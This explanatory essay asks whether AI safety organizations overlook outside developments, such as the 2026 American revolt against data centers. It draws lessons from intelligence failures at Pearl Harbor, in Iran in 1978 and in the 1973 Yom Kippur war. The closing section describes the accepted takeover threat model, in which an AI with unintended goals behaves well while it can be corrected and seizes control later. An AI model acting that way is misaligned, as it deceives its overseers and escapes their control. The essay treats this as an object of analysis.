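# Why AI safety organizations might miss warning signs from outside their field

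## The question and the study of failed warnings

AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It is done in nonprofits, company teams, government institutes, universities and the foundations that fund them, mostly by people who study AI models or the rules that companies and governments should set for those models. How AI turns out also depends on money, elections, public opinion and relations between states, among other things. An outside development is a change in one of these other factors that alters AI's course. The question is whether organizations that concentrate on the models are likely to miss the warning signs of outside developments. A warning sign is evidence, available beforehand, that should make a careful observer think the change is more likely.

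One development outside AI safety in 2026 was widespread American opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" (very large) centers. In September, *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) described governments restricting data centers before any developer had proposed one. By November 4, after the midterm elections, voters had favored tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centers decided that year, according to Ballotpedia figures reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). The complaints were about electricity, water, noise,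 emissions and the cost of new infrastructure, not loss of control over AI.

The local revolt against data centers has delayed little capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the bans have held up 2.3 gigawatts, against 38 gigawatts due online in 2027. But developers now choose sites without knowing what the local rules will be, and people now vote on AI. Anyone who forecasts the growth of computing power, or who hopes for public support for AI regulation, has reason to care about both changes.

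Whose job in the AI safety field was it to watch for this? The field employed perhaps 1,100 people full-time in 2025, by a rough count that leaves out many academics and Chinese groups. A little over half did technical work. They studied what goes on inside models (interpretability), tried to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend (alignment), or tested models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have teams for this work, as do the British government's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research. The rest worked on policy, advocacy and forecasting at places like the Centre for the Governance of AI, the European Union's AI Office, the Future of Life Institute and Epoch AI.

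None of these bodies focuses mainly on local opposition to data centers. Trade reporters such as Aton did the steady monitoring, as did Data Center Watch, which publishes regular updates on the political risks of American projects. Within the field, then, nobody was specifically responsible for it. Whether that is a fault is a separate question, which scholars who study why intelligence agencies fail to warn have thought about the longest.

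### Signal and noise at Pearl Harbor

In the study of failed warnings, a warning is a judgment that an event is coming, delivered in time to someone who can act on it. An intelligence failure occurs when an organization responsible for warning does not give one that is timely, correct and usable. The classic study of such a failure is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), on the Japanese attack of December 7, 1941. The New York Review of Books credited Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, as the first to apply the concepts of information theory to the intelligence of 1941.

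Two of those concepts, signal and noise, are still used. *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) defines a signal as a piece of evidence that points to an action or to an adversary's intention to take it. Noise is the background of irrelevant or inconsistent evidence, including signs that point the wrong way. Wohlstetter argued that the United States had plenty of signals in 1941, but analysts could not pick them out from "a plethora of irrelevant ones", a phrase from her book quoted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009).

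Officials in Washington had most of the relevant material. American codebreakers could read Japan's main diplomatic cipher, which yielded the intelligence they called MAGIC, and a lower-grade code used by Japanese consulates. In September they intercepted a consular message that showed an unusual interest in the exact position of each ship in Pearl Harbor. Officers thought it was preparation for sabotage.

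The commanders in Hawaii saw little of this. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who led the fleet, received a few decrypts and vague summaries, and General Walter Short, whose Army garrison was there to protect the fleet, received no MAGIC directly. Kimmel's own radio analysts followed Japanese warships by their call signs, but Japan changed the call signs on November 1 and again on December 1, and the analysts lost track of the aircraft carriers. Johnson, a historian at the National Security Agency, writes in *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor* that they concluded some of the carriers were moving south with the fleet and the rest were safe in home waters. The carriers they thought were in home waters crossed the north Pacific in total radio silence, as Inside Science recounts, and their aircraft killed most of the 2,403 men who died.

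Nobody in Washington read the evidence as pointing to Hawaii, mainly because so much of it pointed elsewhere. According to *The War Reaches America*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, many officers spent the summer and much of the autumn expecting Japan to attack Siberia once Germany had beaten the Soviet Union. Attention then turned south, because the American embargo had made Japan desperate for oil, which the Dutch East Indies had, and one naval force was plainly heading for Indochina. On November 27 the heads of the Army and Navy sent President Roosevelt a list of places that Japan might attack. It named the Burma Road, Thailand, Malaya, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and Russia's Pacific provinces, but not Hawaii.

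The list was reasonable, since Japan did intend to strike in Southeast Asia, but that correct expectation led American planners to overlook Pearl Harbor. Yet the idea of a raid there was familiar. American war plans had assumed one for years, and the secretary of the Navy had raised the possibility in January. The reasoning for a raid was also simple, because any large Japanese campaign in the Pacific, wherever it was going, would be safer with the American fleet out of the way. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, reasoned this way, but American planners did not expect him to.

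Wohlstetter argues that the failure looks inexcusable only in hindsight. She compared the historian to a reader of detective stories who turns to the last page first and then finds the clues easy to spot. Signals that later writers called unmistakable were ambiguous in December 1941, and some were inconsistent with an attack on Hawaii. Amy Zegart, a scholar of spy agencies, notes in a film for the Hoover Institution that there had also been false alarms about Pearl Harbor itself.

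Noise explains only part of the failure, though. Edwin Layton, Kimmel's intelligence chief, argued that the key to Japan's intentions lay in a naval code that the Americans did not break until February 1942. If he was right, they failed partly because they lacked information. The historian Gordon Prange mostly blamed the commanders in Hawaii, who he thought knew enough to be on their guard. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, a study for the CIA, drew attention to national stereotypes and wishful thinking.

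Johnson accepts the noise thesis as a description of 1941, but he finds it hard to see how anyone doing rigorous analysis could have missed the signs. Only one man in Army intelligence, Colonel Rufus Bratton, seems to have been trying to combine the various sources on the Far East. The few senior officials who saw the decrypts had minutes to read each one and no files to compare it against. If Johnson is right, the amount of noise depends partly on how much work an organization puts into sorting its information.

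### Five steps from evidence to action

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, and the business blog SKMurphy (2018) reprints much of the foreword. Schelling feared a "poverty of expectations", meaning a routine obsession with a few dangers that are familiar but may not be likely. He did not think unskilled reading of signals was the main danger. He also listed many ways a government can be surprised, from gaps in intelligence to alarms that have rung so often that somebody has disconnected them.

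It helps to sort such a catalogue by the steps needed for a warning to work, all of which had problems at Pearl Harbor. Somebody must look for the evidence, read it correctly, and question the assumptions that colleagues share. Then somebody must pass the warning to the people who need it, and those people must act.

What an organization examines depends on its priorities. The Navy's codebreaking unit in Hawaii, reputedly its best, had started on the naval code that Layton thought decisive, but superiors moved the unit to a different code, which never yielded anything useful. Consular traffic also had a low priority, so codebreakers did not decrypt the September message about the ships until October.

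Even a direct warning can be misread. On November 27 the War Department told Short that hostile action was "possible at any moment" and ordered him to carry out reconnaissance. At about the same time, Hawaii also received a less important message from Army intelligence about subversive activities. Short put his command on alert only against sabotage. Much of Hawaii's population was of Japanese descent, and his superiors had described sabotage as the first thing to expect. But General John DeWitt in San Francisco had received a vaguer warning three days earlier, and he put the harbor on alert and asked for authority to deploy air and ground forces.

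Shared assumptions are harder to catch because agreement feels like confirmation. The Army and the Navy may each have relied on the other's judgment that Japan would strike in the Far East. Schelling described why planners fail to question such a judgment. A contingency they have not considered seems strange to them, they take what is strange to be improbable, and they see no need to consider what is improbable. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, later said that Hawaii had worried him less than other places because it was the best equipped. Schelling commented that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target".

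Officials failed to pass the warning on because of secrecy and rank. Laurance Safford, the Navy's senior codebreaker, read the message about ship positions and drafted a blunt warning to Kimmel. Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, the chief of naval war plans, had taken control of what intelligence went out, and after a fierce dispute the draft stayed in Washington. Officials withheld other material for fear of exposing a source; Schelling likened such intelligence to a string of pearls too precious to wear. Marshall sent a last warning on the morning of the attack, but the Army's radio link to Honolulu was down. The warning went by commercial telegraph instead, and a bicycle messenger delivered it after the bombing.

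The remaining failures were in how people acted on the warnings. Short reported to Washington that he had alerted his command against sabotage. Nobody there noticed that the main message had ordered something else, and he took their silence for approval. Short also assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed that the Army's radar was fully operating. They met on December 1, 2 and 3, but neither found out that he was wrong.

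The steps are not strictly sequential, because an assumption at the third can determine what people look for at the first. Wohlstetter held that the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision. Separating the steps still helps in choosing a remedy. Hiring more analysts would not have solved the problem with Turner, and a better courier would not have helped while the people writing the messages expected an attack on Thailand.

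### How far the comparison holds

Intelligence agencies face opponents who hide their plans. Radio silence and new call signs were deliberate attempts to do so, and they worked. Most developments outside AI safety unfold in public, in ballot measures, council minutes, company accounts, opinion polls and legislative hearings, so following them takes patience more than secret sources. Companies and governments do keep plans secret, but on the whole an AI safety organization should find it easier to gather evidence than Layton did. It may well find it harder to sort that evidence, because the public record is nearly endless and most of it will never matter.

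The difference in duty is more important. The United States founded the CIA after the war largely because no organization had put the pieces together in 1941, and Zegart describes preventing another such surprise as the agency's first mission. Kimmel and Short also had an assigned duty, to protect the fleet, whereas AI safety organizations choose their subjects. A laboratory that studies the inner workings of language models and overlooks a moratorium in Oklahoma has not failed at anything it set out to do, so by the definition above it cannot have an intelligence failure. But even if every organization has good reasons for its choice of subject, the field as a whole may still leave something important uncovered. Schelling's catalogue also includes this problem, in the form of contingencies that everybody assumes somebody else is taking care of.

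Most of these cases also lack a planner like Yamamoto. A change in public opinion builds up from thousands of separate decisions, and it can be hard to say even afterwards when it began. Even for planned attacks, some scholars doubt that usable signs always exist beforehand. Safford knew that his draft should go to Kimmel, but a warning about AI has no obvious recipient.

### Surprise about timing and surprise about the subject

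*Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (Bar, 2025) uses a distinction from a 1983 book by Zvi Lanir between two kinds of surprise, which call for different fixes. A situational surprise comes from a known threat that an agency thought unlikely in the circumstances or at that time. A fundamental surprise is one the agency never considered possible, often from a place or group it had not asked anyone to cover. Shmuel Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, counts Pearl Harbor as situational, because relations with Japan were bad enough for Washington to take the threat seriously and the fault lay in misreading signals. The atomic bomb was a fundamental surprise for Japan's leaders, who knew of the science but thought the weapon infeasible.

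After a situational surprise, in which an agency misjudges a known enemy, it can usually recover fast because it already has the linguists, sources and files. After a fundamental surprise, it has to build them from nothing. Bar's own cases show that the distinction is less clear than the terms suggest. American codebreakers had only a handful of Japanese linguists before the war, so they recovered slowly from a surprise that he calls situational. He suggests that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a fundamental surprise for the United States, whose intelligence requirements did not include hijacked airliners as weapons, but Israel had planned and held exercises for that scenario. Whether a surprise is fundamental seems to depend more on what an organization has decided to watch for than on the event itself.

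If an AI model gained a dangerous ability two years before researchers expected, that would be a situational surprise. The researchers would have foreseen the ability but misjudged its timing, and better measurements might have helped. The revolt against data centers fits neither category neatly. People have long fought power lines and quarries near their homes, and a safety researcher would probably have called such a revolt possible if asked. But most of the field had chosen to work on other subjects, so its organizations had few people who understood zoning boards or electricity rates. Better tests of models would not have filled that gap, because someone would first have had to decide that zoning boards were worth watching.

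## What an organization looks for, in Iran in 1978 and in AI safety research

On January 16, 1979, after a year of protests, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, left the country for good. The United States lost one of its closest allies in the Middle East to a revolution led by Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric whose speeches CIA analysts knew mainly from newspapers. Robert Bowie, the head of the CIA's analysis center, had already asked a consultant, Robert Jervis, to find out why the agency was so slow to see the danger. Jervis was a political scientist who studied how governments misread one another. He published his review in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), after the CIA declassified it.

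Before Pearl Harbor, Washington had most of the relevant material but misread it. In Iran, the problem began earlier, in the search for evidence, because much of what mattered happened among people American officials had little reason to follow.

### What the CIA was watching

The CIA's station in Tehran was not large. The agency's collectors gave high priority to communism in the region, terrorism against Americans, and the security of US listening posts in Iran, which picked up Soviet communications and signals from Soviet missile tests. Iran's internal politics was not on their list of priorities. In Washington, two CIA analysts covered Iranian politics and two covered the economy. The intelligence offices of the State and Defense departments each had somebody nominally responsible for Iran, but neither had an expert on its politics.

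Jervis found almost no reports on Iran's domestic politics from SAVAK, the Shah's secret police. SAVAK knew a great deal about the protests but kept it to itself, so the CIA's analysts lacked information more than they were misled. A popular explanation for the failure is nonetheless that the CIA got its information from SAVAK, which had every reason to play down the Shah's opponents. Bowie himself believed this, which suggests that senior officials thought the analysts had far more information than they did. The agency did rely on SAVAK for some other subjects. The Wilson Center's *The Carter Administration and the "Arc of Crisis"*, a collection of declassified documents, includes a November 1976 review of reporting from Iran, in which the intelligence officer David Blee noted that the Americans depended on SAVAK for information about terrorism and relied on it heavily for Iraq.

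The Americans could have asked, but few did. Embassy officials avoided the Shah's opponents for fear of offending him, and almost none of them spoke good Farsi. The dissidents they did meet mostly belonged to the National Front, a secular, middle-class movement that played only a small part in the revolution. According to Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence*, an article adapted from a 1984 talk, embassy officers did not meet directly with religious leaders until March 1978. Khomeini's sermons circulated freely on cassette, and the CIA's leading Iran analyst told the station where in the Tehran bazaar to look for them, but Washington received only one tape. Nobody interviewed rank-and-file protesters about their grievances or about which leaders they respected.

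Blee's review, written two years before the crisis, included requests for this sort of information. Blee urged the embassy to have the widest possible range of contacts and to learn how ordinary Iranians saw their situation. But those requests took up a few lines in a long document that also dealt with oil, narcotics, arms purchases and Iran's relations with its neighbors. Blee judged the reporting on most topics to be very satisfactory, and an update in August 1978 rated the coverage of domestic politics "first rate".

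Jervis points out that officials' belief in Iran's stability reinforced itself. Because they thought the country was stable, they gave its politics a low priority, so they knew little about anyone outside the elite. That left them with little reason to doubt that Iran was stable, and only events in the street could break the circle.

### The August 1978 assessment

Those events began in January 1978, when police fired on religious demonstrators in Qom. When mourners gathered forty days later, rioting broke out in Tabriz, and the cycle of deaths and commemorations continued into the spring. In August a fire at a cinema in Abadan killed more than 400 people, and many Iranians blamed the government. On September 8 the Shah imposed martial law on Tehran and eleven other cities, and soldiers shot demonstrators in the capital.

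In late August 1978, during the protests, the CIA issued *Iran After the Shah*, a study of whether the throne would pass smoothly to the Shah's successor. Newspapers soon widely quoted a sentence from its preface: "Iran is not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation." That sounds like a verdict on the protests, though the analysts had finished the study in early summer, when the streets were fairly quiet. Jervis found no sign that anyone had asked whether it still made sense to issue it by then. He also found the larger omission that from mid-1977 to early November 1978, the agency produced no paper whose main subject was whether the opposition could bring down the regime.

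The CIA's senior political analyst knew Iran's language and culture extremely well, and that summer he completed a long paper on the religious leadership. He and his colleagues expected the Shah's serious difficulties to come in the mid-1980s, when oil production would drop and he would be preparing to hand over to his son, and they had written several long papers looking ahead to that decade. The agency's economists tracked inflation and bottlenecks, but they rarely worked with the political analysts, so the CIA had little to say about how the oil boom was affecting the loyalties of shopkeepers and artisans who were losing money and influence.

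Analysts chose which facts to collect based on their theory of what kept the Shah in power. According to Kitchens, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed that his power rested on the army and the security services, and that they therefore needed to monitor only the loyalty of those forces and the Shah's own confidence. They were right about the army, at least, which stayed loyal until very late in 1978. The State Department's analysts gave more weight to popular support and the economy. They wanted to know how deep the discontent went and whether secular intellectuals and religious traditionalists were joining forces.

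State's analysts were more worried as a result. Their daily summary for January 29, 1978, reported that the Shah's Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963, when he had suppressed an earlier wave of protest, according to the notes to a House Intelligence subcommittee report. But asking a better question helped the analysts only in part. In late September, less than four months before the Shah lost power, the State Department drafted a paper saying that he no longer appeared to be in immediate danger, although he might not last another two years.

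### A belief that events could not disprove in time

Most analysts were calm because they expected the Shah to use force if the protests seriously threatened him. He had a large and loyal army but had not ordered it to crush the protests, so the analysts concluded that the threat was not serious.

Jervis thinks this was a sensible inference, since he could recall no other recent case of a mass uprising overthrowing an entrenched ruler whose security forces were still united and working. But the belief could not be tested until it was too late. Bigger demonstrations did not count against it, because analysts took the Shah's restraint as proof that he was safe. Only the near-collapse of the regime could show that he would hold back even then. Limited repression reassured them just as much. When the Shah put Isfahan under martial law in August, the Defense Intelligence Agency read it as a sign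 that he would use whatever force he needed, as Balzer recounts in *Policy, Perception, and Misperception* (2019). The analysts also believed that the opposition was too diverse to stay together, and that belief could not be tested in time either.

The analysts could have protected themselves by writing down how much disorder they thought the Shah would tolerate. In December 1977, when the protests were small, observers first predicted a crackdown, and they kept predicting one through 1978 as the protests grew. Nobody remarked that the level of disorder at which he was expected to act kept rising. Jervis argues that with a stated threshold, the analysts' predictions would have failed sooner, and they would have been more likely to reconsider.

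The government already had evidence about the Shah's character in its files. Balzer quotes a 1951 embassy assessment that called the Shah's "fears, questionings, and indecisiveness" permanent. The Shah fled the country during the 1953 coup that saved his throne, and in 1963 his prime minister, not the Shah himself, ordered troops to fire on demonstrators. By 1978 the Shah also had cancer, which the CIA did not know. Jervis suspects that the Shah did not want a bloody crackdown to leave his inexperienced son at the mercy of the generals.

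The analysts also overlooked their own government's policy. American diplomats were urging the Shah to keep liberalizing, while the CIA's forecasts assumed he would crack down. When Jervis asked about the contradiction, the analysts were startled and said they had not noticed it. The agency did not let them comment on American policy, and they had evidently stopped thinking about it.

A wider search might not have prevented the surprise. Journalists, scholars and other governments had less reason to believe in the Shah, but most were about as slow to see the revolution coming. The academics the CIA consulted tended to picture the opposition as liberal and middle-class. Jervis concludes that better analysis would have made the CIA less certain but would not have led it to a fundamentally different judgment. Kitchens thinks the House subcommittee was not entirely fair to blame weak intelligence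 collection, since Washington had plenty of accurate reports about the riots but did not understand what they meant.

There was also little demand for the information. UPI's *House panel spreads blame for spook goof* (1979) quotes an analyst who told the subcommittee, "Until recently, you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran." Balzer puts most of the blame on the White House, which he says never reconsidered its support for the Shah, even when the reports turned dire in September. So more contacts in the bazaar probably would not have changed the outcome. But if the CIA had been less certain, it might at least have commissioned the paper that nobody wrote.

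### What AI safety researchers publish

AI safety has no central office that sets priorities, so the closest thing to a record of what its researchers look at is their published work. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to pick out those that might be about safety or ethics. A second model, given longer instructions, kept the papers in which safety or ethics was at least as important as any other goal, and recorded their subjects, methods and evidence.

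This left 2,182 safety papers. The yearly number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when safety papers made up 6.4% of all the papers the conferences accepted and overtook ethics papers in number.

Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were on one of three subjects. Of these, 761 were on interpretability, 422 were on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find ways to make it misbehave, and 398 were on training models to behave as intended. In six years there were 21 papers on policy and governance and 6 on strategy and forecasting.

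The safety papers also relied on an equally narrow range of evidence. Almost all of them used automated metrics, which are scores a computer calculates from a model's output. Very few included information from people or from systems already in use. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because one paper can use several methods.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers (%) | Ethics papers (%) |
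|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8 | 68.5 |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6 | 2.2 |
| Attacks on models | 21.4 | 3.5 |
| Studies of people | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Data from participants | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| Systems already in use | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Audits of a system | 0.4 | 4.9 |

Only 11.3% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics abstracts. The coding rules did not count a reference to catastrophic risk by itself, so a paper about preventing human extinction could be recorded as mentioning no harm to people. The 11.3% therefore measures attention to specific social harms and is weak evidence about whether the researchers care what happens to people.

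Silva and Oduro designed the count to test how safety research treats racism. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Elsewhere in the collection, they found studies showing that filters for toxic language, and the training that makes models better behaved, can harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers who did those studies presented them as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the studies fell outside the safety papers partly because their sorting rules put most work on social bias under ethics. Still, the harms were side effects of safety researchers' own methods, and a safety team that read only safety papers would probably have missed them.

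### How far to trust the count

This result depends largely on the definition of safety, which covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. A study of voters or electricity prices would hardly ever meet it. Silva and Oduro chose this definition because it matches the policies that leading AI companies publish, and they note that it is narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which also covers systemic risks. They compared their labels with those from Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's study of co-authorship, which defined safety more broadly. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety, the first model gave only 27% the same label.

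Classification by a language model adds some error. When a different model repeated the second-stage decision about which papers to keep, the two agreed 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance because most papers passed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.46, so the total of 2,182 is rough. Kappa was higher for the social harm label, at 0.70, and errors of this size are unlikely to explain the gap between 93.8% and 1.1%.

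The choice of conferences matters more to the question of outside developments. The count leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, and machine-learning conferences publish little on governance. The count even misses much of the work the field is best known for. Only 28 papers dealt mainly with tests for dangerous capabilities, deception by models, biological risk or control (keeping a model in check even if its aims are bad). Just 11 of those were on tests for dangerous capabilities, which are a large part of the work of METR and Britain's AI Security Institute.

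Nearly half of the field's full-time staff worked on policy, advocacy or forecasting in 2025, but those subjects make up little more than 1% of the conference papers. The papers are decent evidence of what technical researchers study, but not of what policy staff follow. The staff numbers also don't show whether people in policy jobs watch utility commissions and opinion polls or only bills about AI.

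Silva and Oduro suggest a feedback loop similar to the one in Tehran. AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to act when a model crosses certain thresholds, nearly all of which concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which tests get built, and that the tests influence which research gets funded and published. If so, papers on dangerous-capability tests should be common, but in their own figures they are not. A simpler explanation is that researchers publish what they can measure quickly on a model they can run themselves. That would exclude developments outside the field just as effectively, even if nobody had decided they were unimportant.

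### A broader literature that is still about machines

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to the idea that AI safety is mainly about preventing human extinction. They searched two general databases for AI papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", added others by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after screening and reading. The largest group dealt with models that fail on mislabeled or unusual data (noise and outliers). Many others dealt with how to keep AI systems from doing damage while they learn by trial and error. Trust, accountability and human health also came up often in the abstracts.

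The search ended on November 1, 2023, before most of the growth that Silva and Oduro recorded, so it doesn't cover how the field has changed since. It does show that engineers have long worked on safety for reasons unconnected with superintelligence. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks into eight types, all of them ways for an AI system to go wrong, such as adversarial attacks, lack of monitoring and changes in the data a model receives. Their selection rules made this likely, because they excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. The rules would have excluded a study of why a town turned against a data center, for example.

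Adding the ethics literature would have helped less than one might expect. Of the 4,226 ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's collection, 33 were mainly about environmental and societal impact, the heading closest to the complaints about water and electricity that drove the revolt against data centers. Another 140 were about regulation and standards. Local newspapers would have been more useful for anticipating the revolt than either set of conference papers.

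A researcher who measures only models will collect nothing to suggest that electricity bills matter, and so will have no reason to look into them. The CIA likewise collected little to suggest that the bazaar mattered. The researcher's problem is easier to fix, because learning about the bazaar required Farsi and risked offending the Shah, while reading about electricity bills involves neither difficulty.

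A belief like the one about the Shah's army would be harder to deal with. Suppose an AI safety organization assumed that governments would step in once AI became truly dangerous, and took their inaction as a sign that it was not dangerous yet. More reading would not help, because every month of inaction would seem to confirm the assumption. The organization would have to say in advance what kind of incident should make a government act, and then notice if such an incident passed without a response.

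Technical researchers can change what they study. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about understanding how models work. By 2025 that share had fallen to a third, and most papers were about attacking or restraining models. Silva and Oduro link this shift to the spread of chatbots. The American embassy in Tehran changed its habits too. It began trying to establish regular contact with clerics and bazaar merchants in January 1978, after the police had fired on the crowd in Qom.

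## How an accepted threat model shapes the reading of evidence

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together at about two in the afternoon on October 6, 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Four-fifths of the Israeli army were reservists who had only begun to mobilize that morning. Five Egyptian infantry divisions attacked across the Suez Canal, where 450 Israeli soldiers held 16 small forts. On the Golan Heights, Syria sent 1,400 tanks against 177 Israeli tanks. More than 2,600 Israelis died in the 19-day war.

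The CIA's analysts had known little about the Iranians who mattered in 1978, but Israeli officers in 1973 knew the Egyptian army's units, commanders and weapons, and even had its plan of attack. *Enigma*, Brookings' account of Israel's intelligence failure, judges that few intelligence agencies in history have had so much valuable information before a battle. But the officers interpreted that information to fit their theory about what Egypt was waiting for.

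### The Concept

Israelis call this theory the Concept. According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, the theory had two premises. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyze the Israeli air force on the ground. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

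The premise about Syria was correct, since the two countries did attack together. But it made the premise about Egypt more dangerous, because wrongly ruling out an Egyptian attack also meant ruling out a Syrian one. If Egypt lacked the aircraft, the premises implied that neither country would attack, whatever Syria's army was doing on the Golan.

The Concept had an excellent source. Around 1969 Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's President Nasser, offered his services to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He later became a confidant of Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. Marwan reported, with supporting documents, that Sadat would not fight without Arab partners and an answer to Israel's air force, meaning Soviet long-range bombers and Scud missiles. The Israeli journalist Amir Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War*, stresses that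 the theory described what Egypt's leaders really thought and was not the analysts' invention. Sadat had also threatened war for years without starting one, so the theory seemed to have passed several tests.

During 1972 Sadat changed his mind and settled on a smaller war. His army would cross the canal, hold a strip of the Sinai under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and force negotiations over the land Israel had taken in 1967. He did not need the bombers on the list for that. According to Oren, Scuds, which were also on the list, had reached Egypt by early summer 1973, though Israeli analysts argued about them and decided that the Egyptian army probably could not use them yet.

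The analysts went on looking for aircraft. According to an opinion essay in Tablet, Israelis watched the ports for cargo that looked like airplane fuselages and were reassured to find little of it, while anti-aircraft missiles arrived unnoticed in smaller packages. The essay cites no evidence for this story, but the story fits what historians have established about Sadat's change of plan. If the story is true, the Israelis were accurately tracking aircraft deliveries after Sadat's plan had stopped depending on them.

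### How officers explained the warnings

The Egyptian and Syrian deployments that autumn were larger than any before and faced the front lines. Israeli military intelligence thought the Egyptian build-up was an exercise, because Egypt had held similar exercises in the past, and that the Syrian one was defensive.

On September 25, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to tell Prime Minister Golda Meir that a very sensitive source had reported the Syrian army in position to attack. He thought Egypt would join in. The next day the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, and his head of research, Aryeh Shalev, dismissed the warning as vague and probably guesswork. Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer, who ran the Jordan desk and had listened to the conversation, told Shalev that it meant war with both countries. According to Brookings, Shalev called him an alarmist.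 The defense minister, Moshe Dayan, also thought war unlikely, but he sent an armored brigade to the Golan anyway. The brigade doubled Israel's tank strength there, and Brookings credits it with saving the front.

On the night of October 4, Israeli eavesdroppers learned that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. Zeira later testified that this troubled him because he could not explain it. On October 5 his branch still rated the probability of war as low, or "lower than low".

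Zeira knew that his analysts might be wrong, and he relied on secret listening devices inside Egypt as a check on them. But the devices ran for only a few hours in the days before the war, and they picked up nothing unusual. Historians say that Zeira refused to switch them on earlier because he did not expect an attack and did not want to risk losing them. Zeira denied this. The Agranat Commission found, in more general terms, that he had failed to use measures that might have produced important information because he already believed the build-up was harmless. Israeli leaders took the silence of the devices as one more reason not to worry.

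An analyst who explains away warning signs one at a time can greatly underestimate a threat without making an obvious mistake about any of them. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of war at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then sees five independent signs, each twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not. Each sign doubles the odds, so after five they are 32 to 19, or a chance of about 63%. A second analyst finds a harmless explanation for each sign, decides that the sign is just as likely in peacetime, and stays at 5%.

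The real signs were not independent, because an exercise would explain many of them at once. Analysts took more troops to mean a bigger exercise, so the evidence for war seemed to support their view as it accumulated. Like the belief Jervis found in the Iranian case, theirs was one that events could not disprove in time. They might have avoided this problem by writing down beforehand what they would not expect to see during an exercise. For example, an Egyptian exercise would be unlikely to make an allied government fly its advisers' families out of the country.

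### What the Agranat Commission concluded

The commission gave three reasons for the failure. The officers responsible had kept relying on the Concept after it was obsolete. Zeira had promised the army that he could always warn it in time to call up the reserves, but the commission found no grounds for that promise. His branch had also misjudged the many warning reports it received in the last days. Because commanders trusted Zeira's promise, they had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with the standing army alone.

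The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar. Shalev had testified that he treated the Concept flexibly and was willing to reconsider it from time to time. The commission compared this testimony with his department's papers and found that the department's estimates had never departed from the Concept. It also criticized the system, in which only military intelligence evaluated intelligence for the government. Israel later created a unit to argue against the prevailing estimate.

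Oren thinks the commission blamed the wrong assumption. By his account, Dayan and Elazar had set aside the "low probability" estimate a day and a half before the war and were acting on the suspicion that it might come. They still did not call up the reserves, because they believed the regular army could hold off an attack. Oren also notes that the commission spared the politicians, whose refusal to bargain over the Sinai had given Sadat a reason to fight. In a 2018 essay for INSS, an Israeli security institute, Moshe Yaalon, a later chief of staff, agrees that the Concept alone does not explain what went wrong. He traces the rigid thinking to euphoria over the victory of 1967.

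Americans made a similar mistake without having won that victory, so national pride cannot be the whole explanation. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* records that its analysts also expected Arab military weakness to prevent an attack. They did not consider that a leader might start a war for political gain even if he could lose it. Analysts in both countries had asked whether Egypt could win and concluded that it could not, but this was little help in predicting what Sadat would do.

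### The takeover model

A threat model describes what could cause harm, by what steps, and what evidence would give advance warning. In the best-known one in AI safety, roughly, developers train a highly capable system that turns out to have goals they did not intend. It behaves well while people can correct it, and takes control once they cannot. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls this the conventional account and attributes versions of it to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Toby Ord and Joseph Carlsmith, among others.

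The accepted threat model usually comes with a view about speed. According to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), many people in AI safety now believe that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterward. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this view, partly because very well-informed people hold it.

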